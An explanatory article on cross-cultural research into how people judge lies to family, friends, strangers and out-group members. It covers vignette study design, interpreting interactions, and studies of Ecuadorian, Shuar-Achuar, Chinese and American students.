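# Judging lies to family, friends and strangers in different cultures

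## Who is lied to, who benefits and who judges

Psychologists and communication researchers have long studied how people judge lies, usually by describing a lie in a few sentences and asking readers how acceptable it is. They vary one detail, such as the motive, the stakes or the liar's relationship to the person lied to, to see whether the answers change. Some have asked the same questions in different countries, for example of students in Ecuador and the United States or in China and the United States, to find out whether cultures differ in how much honesty they think a person owes to relatives and to everyone else.

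A woman who does not want to lend her phone might tell her sister, a friend or a stranger on a railway platform that the battery is dead. Her words and motive are the same, yet many people would judge the lie differently depending on who hears it, and they would not all rank the three lies in the same order. Some would say that her sister has the strongest claim to the truth, while others would think that a sister can put up with a small lie, whereas the stranger may badly need to make a call.

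### What counts as a lie

Here, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. *Theoretical Foundations Exploring Deception Characteristics* (Skrobák, 2024) attributes nearly the same definition to the philosopher Sissela Bok. Because this definition depends on the speaker's belief, the woman has still lied even if her phone has in fact died in her bag without her noticing and what she said is true. The linguists Coleman and Kay, however, counted actual falsehood among the marks of a typical lie, alongside deliberateness and the intention to deceive, so by their account hers would be a less typical lie.

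In *De ongezouten waarheid*, a thesis on white lies in Dutch, van Dijk (2018) explains that the intention to deceive is the most disputed part of the definition. Both speaker and hearer know that a bald-faced lie is a lie, so it can hardly be meant to deceive, and van Dijk prefers a definition that includes such lies. Leaving them out makes little difference here, because participants in these studies mostly judge lies that the liar hopes will work.

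Lying is also narrower than deceiving, since someone who pretends to be asleep deceives without saying a word. Bell and DePaulo (1996), in *Liking and lying*, describe another option, which is to squirm away from the truth without necessarily lying.

An acceptability rating is a number on a fixed scale that shows how acceptable a participant finds a described lie. Oliveira and Levine (2008), in *Lie Acceptability*, use that phrase for a person's general attitude to deceptive communication, which they measured with a questionnaire given to 312 people. Those who scored high tended to be more narcissistic and less religious. This general score does not show whether someone judges a lie to a sister differently from a lie to a stranger. *Everybody Else Is Doing It* asked participants to imagine themselves in 16 situations and rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to lie, for instance by telling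 a friend that her dull birthday party was lovely. Seiter and Bruschke (2007), in *Deception and Emotion*, asked students in China and the United States how much guilt and shame they would expect to feel. These measures can differ because a person may think a lie wrong, expect to tell it anyway, and feel bad afterwards.

### Acquaintances, strangers and outsiders

A person's in-group consists of the people she counts as her own, such as family, friends or fellow members of a group, and her out-group consists of people who belong to a different group. A stranger is someone she does not know, and an acquaintance is someone she knows slightly. Either may belong to her own group or to another. For example, a stranger may come from her town and attend her church, while a colleague she has known for ten years may belong to a religious community that has quarrelled with hers for generations. A study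 that varies only how well people know each other therefore gives no direct evidence about the effect of group membership, and vice versa.

In *Is lying ever justifiable?*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Venhorst (2014) told 85 people that they had a partner, who came from their own group, another group or neither. The partner did not exist. Group membership had no effect on how acceptable participants found it to lie to the partner. But this is weak evidence that group membership does not matter, because the manipulation check, which tested whether participants had responded to the set-up as intended, failed. In *Acceptatie van liegen ten opzichte van groepscategorisatie*, a thesis from the same university, Schmerge (2014) found that people thought it more acceptable to lie to an out-group member than to an in-group member. Neither thesis should carry much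 weight, but together they suggest that the result may depend on how the researcher brings the group to mind.

### Four roles in a lie

Every lie has a liar, a target (the person deceived) and a beneficiary (the person who gains), who may be the liar, the target or a third person. Anyone who evaluates the lie is a judge. In the story of the phone, the woman is both the liar and the beneficiary, so the lie is self-serving. If she had told her friend that a bad haircut suited him, he would have been both the target and the beneficiary, and the lie would have been prosocial, meaning it was told to benefit someone other than the liar.

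The difference between the person lied to and the person who benefits is clearest when a third person gains. One question in the survey just described is about a brother or sister who has separated from a spouse and does not want the parents to know. It is only about keeping quiet, but if the parents asked another of their children, who knew of the separation, and he said all was well, he would be lying *to* his family and *for* his family at once. If he told a landlord the same thing, he would be lying to an outsider for his sibling. Loyalty to one's own people is a reason not to lie to them and often a reason to lie for them, so a culture that prizes such loyalty could be strict about the first and lenient about the second. A researcher who asks only about "lies in the family" cannot tell which kind the participants had in mind.

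In daily life, who benefits from a lie tends to vary with who is lied to. For *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships*, DePaulo and Kashy had 77 undergraduates and 70 community members record their social interactions and lies for a week. Participants told fewer lies per interaction to people they felt closer to, and felt more uncomfortable about those lies. Lies to friends were more often altruistic than self-serving, while lies to acquaintances and strangers were more often self-serving. People asked to judge lies they remember telling strangers are therefore largely judging selfish lies, and may condemn them only because they were selfish, not because they were told to strangers.

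*White lies and black lies*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that people find cheating socially distant others more acceptable, citing the comparison of Ecuadorians and Americans, but that they deceive close others more often. In DePaulo and Kashy's diary study, people told close others fewer lies per interaction. Both claims about frequency may be true, because people spend far more time talking to those they are close to, and even a low rate of lying can add up to many lies.

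The judge's position matters too, since people who have just been deceived are answering a different question from people who imagine telling a lie or read about one. Nautilus, in *When Liars Are Perceived as More Moral*, reports an experiment in which most people rated an evaluator who lied to a cook as more moral than one who told her the awful truth, but cautions that this tolerance does not mean people want to be lied to themselves. In an experiment in *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, participants knew for certain that a partner had lied to them about the roll of a die. They then guessed whether a further roll had come up with the number the partner reported, which would have partly excused the lie. They were more likely to think it had when the partner was a stranger than when the partner was a friend, perhaps because a friend's lie hurts more.

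### How a vignette study works

A vignette is a short invented story that participants read. The researcher writes several versions that differ in a single respect. For example, the liar may say the same thing for the same reason, but to a friend in one version and to an acquaintance in another. Participants rate the lie, and the researcher compares the average ratings for each version. The change can be very small. Humrich (2014), in *Cultural influence on the acceptability of lying in an intergroup situation*, gave the target either a typical Chinese or a typical German name.

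Vignettes can separate the effect of the target from the effect of the motive, which the diaries cannot. The researcher can write equal numbers of kind and selfish lies to strangers and to best friends, then see how much the target matters when the motive is the same. However, participants judge on paper, with nothing at stake. They may also want to give the answer they think the researcher expects, which is a kind of white lie (In-Mind's article makes this point about surveys in general). If every participant reads every version, the researcher can compare each person's judgments across versions, but participants can easily guess what the study is about. Showing each person only one version hides the purpose but requires more participants.

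### When two cultures draw the line differently

In a hypothetical study, participants in countries A and B read the same vignettes and rate one self-serving lie from 1 (never acceptable) to 7 (always acceptable). Some read that the target belongs to the liar's in-group, and others that the target belongs to an out-group. The table gives invented average ratings for two possible outcomes.

| Invented outcome | Country | In-group target | Out-group target | Country average | Gap between targets |
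|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap in both countries | A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Same gap in both countries | B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap in country A only | A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Gap in country A only | B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all values of the other factors. Where the gap between lies to insiders and lies to outsiders is the same in both countries, there are two main effects. People in B rate the lie one point higher than people in A whoever the target is (3.5 against 2.5), and people in both countries rate a lie to an outsider one point higher than a lie to an insider. An interaction occurs when the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on another factor. The difference between the two countries' gaps measures it. Here that difference is 1.0 minus 1.0, or zero, so there is no interaction.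 People in B are more lenient about this lie, but they make the same extra allowance as people in A when the target is an outsider.

Where only A has a gap, people in A find the lie much more acceptable when it deceives an outsider, and people in B make no distinction. Both countries still average 3.0, so a researcher who compared only those averages would wrongly report that the cultures agree. The gap is 2.0 points in A and 0 in B, which is a large interaction on a 7-point scale. The main effect of target is one point, as before, because the in-group average across both countries is 2.5 and the out-group average is 3.5, but this effect matches neither country's gap.

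Only an interaction between country and target can show that cultures draw the line between insiders and outsiders differently. A main effect of country shows that countries differ in how they rate lies in general, or perhaps only in how they use the scale, since people in one place may tick higher numbers. A main effect of target shows that people draw a line on average, but not whether they draw it in the same place everywhere. Subtracting one target's rating from the other's within each country removes a habit of ticking high, because the habit raises both ratings equally. It does not remove a habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. If people in B do this and so halve every distance, a moral gap as wide as A's will appear half as wide, and the interaction will be partly an artefact.

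Schmerge reports that people high in individualism found it more acceptable to lie to an out-group member than to an in-group member, and that people low in individualism did not. This pattern alone does not establish an interaction, because a gap can be statistically significant in one group of people but not in another even when the two gaps are nearly the same size. Establishing an interaction requires testing whether the gaps differ from each other by more than chance would produce.

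### Two studies without a cultural comparison

Two vignette studies that do not compare countries suggest what to expect before considering culture. Backbier, Hoogstraten and Meerum Terwogt-Kouwenhoven (1997), in *Situational determinants of the acceptability of telling lies*, asked 180 women aged 30 to 40 to judge lies in twelve kinds of situation, which combined three motives (social, individualistic and egoistic), two levels of importance and two targets (a best friend and an acquaintance). The women judged from two perspectives, their own and another person's. The study tested whether the factors people consider when deciding whether to lie also affect how they judge lies in stories.

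When the women judged from their own perspective, the motive, the importance of the matter and the relationship all influenced their ratings. They seemed to weigh the motive and the importance together. They found a lie more acceptable the more the target's interest was at stake, and less acceptable the more the liar's was. So who benefits from a lie affects its acceptability a good deal, even when the target stays the same.

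The effect of the relationship is harder to interpret, because closeness can count both for and against lying. DePaulo and Kashy point out that lying violates the openness people value in close relationships, but that an altruistic lie can communicate caring. A best friend might therefore have the strongest claim both to the truth about serious matters and to a kind word about a haircut. The comparison is also narrow, because the liar knows both the best friend and the acquaintance, and the study included no strangers or out-group members.

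Dunbar, Gangi and colleagues (2016) came closer to the question of groups in *When Is It Acceptable to Lie?*. Their 259 participants were American undergraduates, and the 24 vignettes varied the seriousness of the lie, whom it benefited, and whether it took place between individuals or between groups. According to Wood's *Our Parents Lied! Honesty Isn't Always the Best Policy*, each student read three interpersonal and three intergroup vignettes. In one interpersonal story, a student named Amy finds that someone has broken her laptop or, in the milder version, her calculator. Her roommate Rosa anonymously gives her money and then lies about knowing where it came from. In the self-serving version Rosa broke the item herself, and in the altruistic version someone else did and Rosa only wanted to help. The story therefore has four versions, and six stories built the same way would account for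 the 24 vignettes.

The students said how likely they would be to use a similar tactic, whether it was appropriate and whether it was ethical, and the researchers averaged the three answers into one measure of acceptability. This measure is a little awkward because it mixes moral judgments with students' predictions of what they would do themselves. Dunbar and colleagues also gave the students Oliveira and Levine's questionnaire on general attitudes to lying, but dropped it from the final analysis because those attitudes made no significant difference.

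The students found altruistic lies and white lies more acceptable, and less deceptive, than self-serving and serious ones. They judged serious, self-serving lies between individuals most harshly. They were more lenient about lies in an intergroup setting, though Wood adds that this probably depends on how serious and how altruistic the lie is. Wood describes the intergroup lies as benefiting a group rather than an individual, so the students may have excused the liar for helping her own group without necessarily thinking it acceptable to deceive outsiders.

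## Ecuadorian and American students

Mealy, Stephan and Urrutia (2007, *International Journal of Intercultural Relations*) compared how acceptable Ecuadorian and Euro-American college students (Americans of European descent) found six kinds of lie. The researchers looked at who gains from a lie and who hears it, comparing lies told to the in-group with lies told to the out-group.

### Six kinds of lie

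The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of lie | Example | Who usually gains |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | A student tells a lecturer that a dull lecture was brilliant. | Either or both |
| Impression management | A man on a first date says he loves hiking, which he hates. | The liar |
| Conflict avoidance | A woman tells her flatmate that she does not mind the noise. | Both |
| Raising another's self-esteem | A coach tells a child who played badly that she played well. | The target |
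| Self-aggrandizement | A student boasts of a prize he never won. | The liar |
| Instrumental lie | A customer says a lamp arrived broken in order to get a refund. | The liar |

The same kind of lie can benefit either the liar or the person lied to. A student who praises a dull lecture may want to cheer up the lecturer or get a better mark, and someone judging the lie would need to know which.

The Euro-American students rated lies as more acceptable overall than the Ecuadorian students did. Both groups were more accepting of lies meant to benefit someone else than of lies meant mainly to benefit the liar, which agrees with what Dunbar and colleagues found among American undergraduates. The students also thought it more acceptable to lie to the out-group than to the in-group.

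The study's abstract gives the direction of these differences but no sample sizes or mean ratings, so the Americans may have been more lenient by a tenth of a point or by two points. It also doesn't describe the out-group, and students may answer differently if they imagine lying to a foreigner rather than to a student at a rival university. In-Mind calls these targets "socially distant others", which is too broad because it also includes strangers from the students' own group.

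The abstract also does not report an interaction between culture and target. Mealy and colleagues write that the preference for lies that benefit others held "in both cultures", but they do not write this about the out-group result. Both samples may have been more accepting of lies to outsiders by the same amount, or one sample may have produced most of the average difference.

The overall difference between the countries is the least secure of the three results, because it is the only one that could arise just from students in one country tending to tick higher numbers.

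### Three explanations and two samples

Mealy and colleagues interpret their results using three measures. Two come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures. Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unpredictable situations. Power distance is how far people, especially those with little power, accept that others have much more. The third measure, independence, is how far people think of themselves as separate individuals with their own traits and goals, rather than as members of a family or group. The Ecuadorian students scored higher on uncertainty avoidance and power distance, and the Euro-American students scored higher on independence.

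Each measure might affect judgments of lying. Someone who dislikes uncertainty needs to rely on what others tell her, so lies harm her more. Where power distance is high, lying to a parent or teacher is disrespectful as well as dishonest. A person who thinks of herself as independent may feel that what she reveals is her own business, and so be more accepting of lies. But power distance and independence could also have the opposite effects. People at the bottom of a hierarchy often have the most need to flatter and conceal, and people who put their relationships first have more reason to tell lies that keep the peace.

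Two samples cannot separate these explanations. Suppose that the Americans' average rating is 0.6 points higher than the Ecuadorians', and that the Americans score 0.5 points lower on uncertainty avoidance, 0.4 points lower on power distance and 0.3 points higher on independence. (These numbers are invented.) Let u, p and i be the amounts by which one extra point on each measure changes the rating. Then:

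0.6 = −0.5u − 0.4p + 0.3i

This is one equation with three unknowns. The whole gap could come from uncertainty avoidance (u = −1.2), power distance (p = −1.5) or independence (i = 2), with the other two values at zero, or each could contribute 0.2 points. Differences in religion, income or the translation of the questionnaire would fit just as well, because with only two samples, anything that differs between them is perfectly correlated with the difference in their ratings.

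Individual students' scores would help test whether uncertainty avoidance explains the gap between the countries. They would support this explanation if, within each country, the students who most disliked uncertainty also condemned lies most, even among those with similar scores on the other measures. That would still not prove it. Researchers would also need data from more countries, including some where the measures don't rise and fall together. In Hofstede's scores, for example, Austria combines low power distance with fairly high uncertainty avoidance, and Singapore has the opposite combination.

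With only two samples, it is also impossible to tell which one is unusual. Bai compared Chinese and American students and likewise found the Americans more accepting, so the gap may have more to do with Americans than with Ecuadorians.

### When a wrong forecast is a lie

These explanations all assume that people in both samples had the same thing in mind when they rated a lie. They also treat Ecuadorians as having one culture, though Ecuador has several. The Shuar and Achuar, for instance, live in the east of the country, speak their own closely related languages, and seem to view lying differently from other Ecuadorians. In *Lying about the future* (2023), Erut, Smith and Barrett reported that people in Shuar-Achuar communities counted a false prediction as a lie even when nobody could have foreseen the events that made it false. Other Ecuadorians and people in twelve other countries did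 not.

*Lying* (Erut, 2021), a doctoral dissertation in anthropology, describes an earlier version of this research in detail. The research began after one of the researchers, who had worked in Shuar communities for two decades, noticed that people there sometimes called something a lie when he would not have. The team started with 67 participants and eight vignettes, two of which turned out to matter most. In one, a Shuar man named Carl promises to attend a meeting on the other side of a river. Heavy rain falls the night before, the river rises and he cannot cross. In the other, a doctor examines a sick girl and tells her parents that she has cancer and will die in six months, but a year later she is still alive.

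Neither man seems to be trying to deceive anyone. Yet Erut estimates that a Shuar-Achuar participant had about a 30% chance of saying that Carl lied (95% interval from 16% to 46%) and about a 90% chance of saying that the doctor did (80% to 97%). The team then gave versions of both stories to 1,950 people recruited online from 13 other populations, one of which consisted of Ecuadorians who were not Shuar or Achuar. None of these populations reliably treated the doctor's statement as more of a lie than Carl's.

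The doctor's story differs from Carl's in several ways, so the researchers changed one thing at a time:

- They made the doctor's test very accurate in one version and unreliable in another. In Carl's story, he asked either experienced fishermen or his wife about the river.
- They reversed the stakes. A dentist wrongly predicted that a child's toothache would get worse, and a truck driver who had promised to take a sick girl to hospital could not reach her because of a storm, and she died.
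- They replaced the doctor with a Shuar shaman, and Carl with a man who was not Shuar.
- They had a doctor give a confident and mistaken opinion about a broken truck, a subject on which he was no expert.

In the dissertation, none of these changes explained the pattern. Participants' judgments depended on whether the speaker had made a prediction or a commitment. With the other factors held constant, the odds that a participant would call the statement a lie were almost five times as high for a prediction as for a commitment, with an interval from under two times to about fourteen. A man who said he was sure it would rain the next day had about a 96% chance of being called a liar when it did not.

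In the published article, Erut and colleagues report that the speaker's expertise, his group membership and the nature of the outcome did influence whether people called something a lie. The dissertation's finding that these made no difference is therefore best treated as provisional, but the split between predictions and commitments appears in both versions. Only the liar's group membership varied, so the results don't show whether lying to an outsider is more acceptable.

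In several of the stories, most participants said both that the speaker lied and that he believed what he was saying. These participants were therefore not using "lie" to mean only statements the speaker thinks are false. Belief still mattered, since participants were less likely to call a statement a lie in the stories where they were more likely to think the speaker believed it.

Erut suggests that the explanation lies in what a prediction claims. A promise expresses an intention, and Carl's intention can be sincere even if a flood prevents him from carrying it out. A flat prediction claims knowledge. There are two ways in which this could make a false prediction a lie:

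1. Nobody can know the future, so anyone who makes an unqualified prediction claims something he cannot know. In that case, even a prediction that comes true is a lie.
2. Some people can know the future in special circumstances, for example through dreams, visions or a shaman's training. In that case, a false prediction shows that the speaker claimed knowledge he did not have, and a true one is not a lie.

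Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by asking people about predictions that come true. Erut and colleagues link the norm to the belief that people can know the future under special circumstances. This fits the second account better, but the dissertation presents the analysis as speculative.

Some caution is warranted because the Shuar-Achuar samples were small and the researchers recruited these participants in their communities, while the others answered online. The difference in setting might affect how readily people accuse a character of lying, but it is harder to see why it would affect judgments of the doctor and not of Carl. The researchers worked with the Shuar and Achuar in Spanish, so mistranslation is not an obvious explanation. However, the participants were bilingual and may have given the Spanish word *mentira* ("lie") a meaning closer to that of a word in their own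 language.

### What Spanish speakers call a lie

Spanish speakers in Ecuador may also differ from Americans in what they call a lie. Hardin (2010), in *The Spanish notion of Lie*, repeated Coleman and Kay's test of three features of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Participants read eight short stories, one for each combination of present and absent features, and judged how far the speaker in each had lied. The researchers could then see which feature contributed most to these judgments.

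For Coleman and Kay's 67 American participants, the speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and then whether the statement was false. Hardin found that belief also came first for speakers of Ecuadorian Spanish, but falsehood came second and intention last, according to a summary in Adha's doctoral dissertation. A false statement with no intention to deceive would therefore come closer to a full lie for these speakers than for the Americans.

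Hardin added five stories about untruths that are common in Ecuador. In one, a person gives directions in an area he does not know, and in another, a shopkeeper tells a customer when a product will arrive although she is not sure. Adha reports that people give such answers to avoid seeming unfriendly or unhelpful. Hardin's participants still considered them lies, but white lies, or *mentiras piadosas* in Spanish, and they put the relationship before accuracy.

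Neither speaker needs to believe that what they say is false, and the shopkeeper may well be right about the delivery. Like the doctor in the Shuar-Achuar study, she claims to know something she does not know, but unlike him, she is aware of this. It is also unclear who benefits. The person who invents directions pleases the traveller for a moment and avoids looking unhelpful, but the traveller gets lost. The traveller is presumably a stranger, so here a wish to be friendly leads people to deceive someone they do not know.

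The order of the three features is not very certain, however. Erut and a larger team gave adapted versions of the eight stories to about 1,300 people in ten countries and found that, across all the populations together, intention mattered most and belief least. Such rankings may be unstable partly because each combination of features has only one story. In the only story where a speaker knowingly says something false without meaning to deceive, a guest politely thanks his boss's wife for a terrible party. If participants in one country are used to treating such polite remarks as lies, intention will seem to matter less to them, even though they are responding to politeness.

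### Rating the same word, judging different acts

Two groups that differ in what they count as a lie can seem to disagree about morality when they do not. Suppose that people in countries X and Y judge every act identically on a scale from 1 to 7. They give a deliberate lie to a friend a 2, a deliberate lie to an outsider a 4, and an honest but mistaken prediction a 5, whoever hears it. A researcher then asks them how acceptable it is to lie to friends and to outsiders, without describing any particular lie.

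People in X think only of deliberate lies, so they answer 2 for friends and 4 for outsiders. People in Y also count mistaken predictions as lies and think of both kinds equally often, so they answer 3.5 for friends and 4.5 for outsiders. Y appears to be a point more lenient on average (4 against 3), and its gap between friends and outsiders is half as wide (1 point against 2). Both differences come entirely from what people mean by "lie". A difference in meaning can therefore produce an interaction between culture and target where there is no moral difference, unlike a habit of ticking high numbers.

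Conversely, if people in Y thought mistaken predictions were worse than deliberate lies, they would seem stricter than people in X.

Researchers can reduce the problem by describing the speaker's belief and motive in each vignette, and by asking separately whether the speaker lied and whether he did something wrong. Erut and the larger team asked both questions. The table gives their estimates of how much each feature of a story raised agreement with the two statements, on a log-odds scale where zero means no effect.

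| Feature of the story | "The speaker lied" | "The speaker did something bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker intended to deceive | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| The statement was false | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| The speaker believed it was false | 1.16 | −0.06 |

Participants were more likely to say that a speaker had lied if he believed his statement was false, but no more likely to say that he had done something bad. There was only one story for each combination, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, people seem to use different standards to judge whether someone lied and whether he did something bad, and a single acceptability rating cannot show which standard a participant used.

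It is unclear how much this affects the comparison of Ecuadorian and American students. The Ecuadorians in Erut's online sample did not share the Shuar-Achuar view of predictions, so that view probably does not explain why Mealy and colleagues' Ecuadorian students were stricter, unless many of those students were Shuar or Achuar. Hardin's research on Spanish speakers would suggest the opposite result, since her participants forgave lies told to be friendly. Both findings could be right if Ecuadorians excuse the shopkeeper's guess but strongly disapprove of boasting and lying for gain. The two samples would then differ most over self-aggrandizing and instrumental lies, and much less over lies that raise another person's self-esteem.

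## Chinese and American students

Mealy, Stephan and Urrutia divided the people a student might lie to into an in-group and an out-group. A parent and a flatmate may both belong to the in-group, but a student may feel free to lie to one and not the other. Bai's doctoral dissertation, *Deception* (2000), compared Chinese and American students and drew finer distinctions.

### Lies to parents, friends and acquaintances

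Bai recruited 100 English-speaking students at a large private university on the west coast of the United States and 100 Mandarin-speaking students at a large public university in Tianjin, China. The questionnaire covered lies to parents, friends or acquaintances, with resources, relationships or self-esteem at stake. Each lie was either harmful or harmless, which gave 18 combinations. The students rated how likely they would be to tell such a lie, how acceptable it was, how well it would succeed and how much shame they would feel.

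The American students said they were more willing to lie than the Chinese students were. They also found lying more acceptable and were more confident of success, but expected to feel more shame. The Chinese students, however, said they were more likely to tell harmless lies.

Bai's abstract gives no result for target, the person lied to. An analysis with four factors (culture, target, stakes and harm) can test 15 main effects and interactions. Even the interaction between culture and target would not show how people judge lies to strangers, because parents, friends and acquaintances all know the liar.

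With 15 possible effects, it is also easy to find one by chance. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The result for harmless lies is therefore more credible if Bai predicted it. Bai set out five specific hypotheses about differences between the two cultures, but the abstract does not list them.

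The other American results could come from a habit of ticking higher numbers. The Americans scored higher on both acceptability and shame, which one would expect to move in opposite directions. They may really have been both more tolerant of lying and more ashamed of it, but the difference in acceptability alone is weak evidence that Americans are more lenient.

This objection does not overturn the result for harmless lies, because the Chinese students already scored higher on willingness to tell them, and correcting for the habit would lower the Americans' scores. Whether a lie does any harm seems to have mattered more to the students in Tianjin than to those in the United States.

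### Which students are more lenient?

Two years later, Bai and two American communication researchers gave students in both countries a questionnaire about how socially acceptable various lies were (Seiter, Bruschke and Bai, 2002, *Western Journal of Communication*). The scenarios varied the liar's motive and relationship to the target.

*Perceived Social Acceptability of Deception as a Function of Culture* (Parrott, 2012) compared Finns with the Chinese and American groups, and its results are indirect evidence of which country's students were more lenient. On average, the Finns' ratings were midway between the other two groups'. They were closer to the Chinese ratings when the motive was good and closer to the American ratings when it was bad. Since motive made slightly more difference to the Finns than to either of the other groups, this pattern suggests that the Chinese students were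 more lenient than the Americans.

These results fit together only if the Chinese were more lenient than the Americans. If the Americans had been more lenient, the Finns would have been fairly strict about well-meant lies, like the Chinese, and fairly lenient about ill-meant ones, like the Americans, so motive would have made less difference to them than to the others. If the Chinese had been more lenient about one kind of motive and the Americans about the other, the Finns' average would not have fallen midway. This is an inference from a few summary statements, and the difference between the Chinese and the Americans could be small, but it is in the opposite direction from the one Bai found in the dissertation.

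Another comparison conflicts with Bai's. *Culture and Deception* (2008), a Communication Currents article by William Sharkey of the University of Hawai'i, describes research with people in Hong Kong, Hawai'i and the mainland United States. The researchers measured how much each participant valued independence or put the group's needs first. Those who strongly valued independence were less motivated to deceive overall than those who put the group first. Independent people were more willing to deceive for their own benefit than for someone else's, while group-minded people were more willing to deceive for others.

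Some of this disagreement may come from what participants counted as deception. In Sharkey's example, someone is asked for an opinion on a co-worker's repulsive outfit and replies by asking when lunch is. Participants with a strong sense of independence rated this reply highly deceptive, while group-minded participants rated it not deceptive at all. It is not a lie as defined here, because a question is not a false statement. If researchers ask about avoiding the truth in general, people who often use such evasions will seem more willing to lie than they are.

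Which lies a study asks about can also reverse a comparison between countries. The ratings in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Bai found for willingness to lie, in which the Chinese students were stricter than the American students overall but more lenient about harmless lies.

| Lies rated | Chinese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless lie | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| A harmful lie | 1.5 | 3.0 |
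| Average when half the lies are harmless | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average when four in five are harmless | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The Americans look more lenient when harmful and harmless lies are equally common, as in Bai's design. The Chinese look more lenient when more than three quarters of the lies are harmless, even though no one's view of any particular lie has changed. This could explain why the two questionnaires gave opposite results, if the 2002 one had more lies that were harmless or well-meant and the students' views of acceptability followed the same pattern as their willingness to lie.

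Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by using the same mixture of lies, because they don't agree on how to classify lies. Guthrie and Kunkel (2013), who study deception between lovers, quote Seiter and Bruschke's remark that "consensus has not emerged around a single typology of motives". Mealy and colleagues used six kinds of lie, Bai used three kinds of stake, and Backbier, Hoogstraten and Meerum Terwogt-Kouwenhoven used three motives that match neither list.

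This weakens the case for seeing Americans as the unusual group because they were more accepting of lies than both Ecuadorian and Chinese students. The two comparisons agree partly because of which lies the researchers described. It is safer to compare how much a lie's harm, motive or target affects judgments within each country.

### Expecting to feel guilty

Seiter and Bruschke asked students to imagine deceiving various people, including friends, spouses and strangers, for reasons such as avoiding conflict or making themselves look better. The students then said how much guilt and shame they would expect to feel. Their answers varied with motive, culture and relationship, but not with gender.

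Unlike Bai's dissertation, Seiter and Bruschke's study included strangers among the targets, but it left them out of the follow-up tests. After finding that relationship mattered, Seiter and Bruschke compared the average for each kind of relationship with the grand mean, which is the average across all of them. The differences from the grand mean must add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and the method tests every category except one. If there were only three kinds of target, and lies to friends scored 0.4 points above the grand mean and lies to spouses 0.1 points below it, lies to strangers would have to score 0.3 points below it. (These numbers are invented and don't indicate the real direction.) The untested category was strangers for relationships and malice for motives.

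The study therefore gives an average for strangers but no follow-up test of whether it differs from the grand mean by more than chance. Seiter and Bruschke could have tested strangers by leaving out a different relationship, or by comparing strangers directly with friends. Neither test would show whether Chinese and American students expect to feel differently about deceiving strangers.

### Guilt about lies that seem acceptable

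People may expect to feel guiltier about one lie than another without finding it less acceptable. According to Day's (2014) encyclopedia entry *Guilt*, guilt comes from judging one's behaviour to be wrong, and shame from judging oneself badly. Someone who feels guilty about a lie has therefore usually found some fault with it. But guilt also depends on who was deceived and on how readily the liar feels guilty, which Day notes varies from person to person.

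For example, a man tells his mother that the hospital has not yet sent her results, because his sister wants to be there when she hears them. He thinks the lie is justified but feels guilty all week, since his mother trusts him and he sees her every day. On his way to work he tells a street fundraiser that he has already given. He thinks this lie is worse, because he told it only for his own convenience, but he forgets it by lunchtime.

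Suppose this pattern follows a simple formula, in which expected guilt is half of how wrong the lie seems plus 0.4 times how close the liar is to the target, with both rated from 1 to 7. If the lie to the mother scores 2 for wrongness and 7 for closeness, the man's guilt is 1.0 + 2.8 = 3.8. If the lie to the fundraiser scores 5 for wrongness and 1 for closeness, his guilt is 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. He expects to feel guiltier about lying to his mother, even though he considers that lie less wrong. A researcher who had only his guilt ratings would conclude that he is stricter about lying to family than to strangers.

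The American diaries that DePaulo and Kashy collected suggest that closeness does work roughly like this. People felt worse about lying to those they were closer to, even though their lies to friends were mostly altruistic and should have been more comfortable if discomfort depended only on how selfish a lie was. But the diaries recorded how people felt about lies they had told, while Seiter and Bruschke's students were predicting how they would feel.

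Ratings of guilt and acceptability can also differ because people may judge a lie's social acceptability by what others would tolerate, but they judge their guilt by their own standards, which may be stricter. Someone who grew up in a strict household might feel bad about giving a false excuse for missing a party, even if they know nobody minds.

In *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations*, 1,583 people from eight cultures responded to a scenario about an international negotiation. The researchers treated deception as the propensity to lie and bribe. People in more collectivist cultures, which put the group's goals ahead of the individual's, reported using more deception and feeling more guilt, shame and disgust afterwards. Because the study compares only eight cultures, one or two unusual ones could have a large effect on the result.

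The American students in Bai's dissertation likewise reported both more willingness to lie and more shame, although researchers usually classify the United States as individualist. The two studies therefore disagree about which kind of culture is readier to deceive, but in both, the people who were readier to deceive also expected to feel worse. There are at least two ways to explain this:

- People who can easily picture themselves telling a lie may also find it easier to picture how they would feel afterwards. Someone who is sure he would never offer a bribe may give a vague, moderate answer when asked how guilty it would make him.
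- People in some places may simply have a habit of ticking high numbers.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing individual lies within each country. If people tick high numbers out of habit, they will do so for every lie, and their ratings will show little about which lies trouble them. If willingness and guilt really rise together, people should feel worst about the lies they are most willing to tell, which seems unlikely for harmless lies.

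The 2007 results on guilt cannot fill gaps in the 2002 results on acceptability, even though the two studies varied similar things in the same two countries. If students expected to feel less guilt about deceiving strangers, this would fit equally well with the view that lying to strangers is more acceptable and the view that it is just as wrong but easier to forget.

### Two universities and a translated questionnaire

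Bai compared students at a private American university with students at a public Chinese one, so the two groups probably differed in family income as well as nationality. Bai also chose the American sample by language, so it may have included English speakers who were not American. A west coast university is likely to have students from Chinese families and some from China itself. If many of them took part, the two samples were more alike than the two countries are, and Bai would have underestimated the differences.

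The students answered in their own languages. Bai used back translation, in which the questionnaire is translated into Chinese and then back into English by someone else, and the result is compared with the original. Bai judged the two versions identical in content. This check is good at catching mistakes, such as a missing "not", but poor at catching differences in connotation. A translator might choose a Chinese word for "shame" that is closer to embarrassment or closer to disgrace, and a second translator could reasonably turn either back into "shame". Students who rate their likely embarrassment will give different numbers from students who rate their likely disgrace, so the higher shame ratings in the American sample are especially uncertain.

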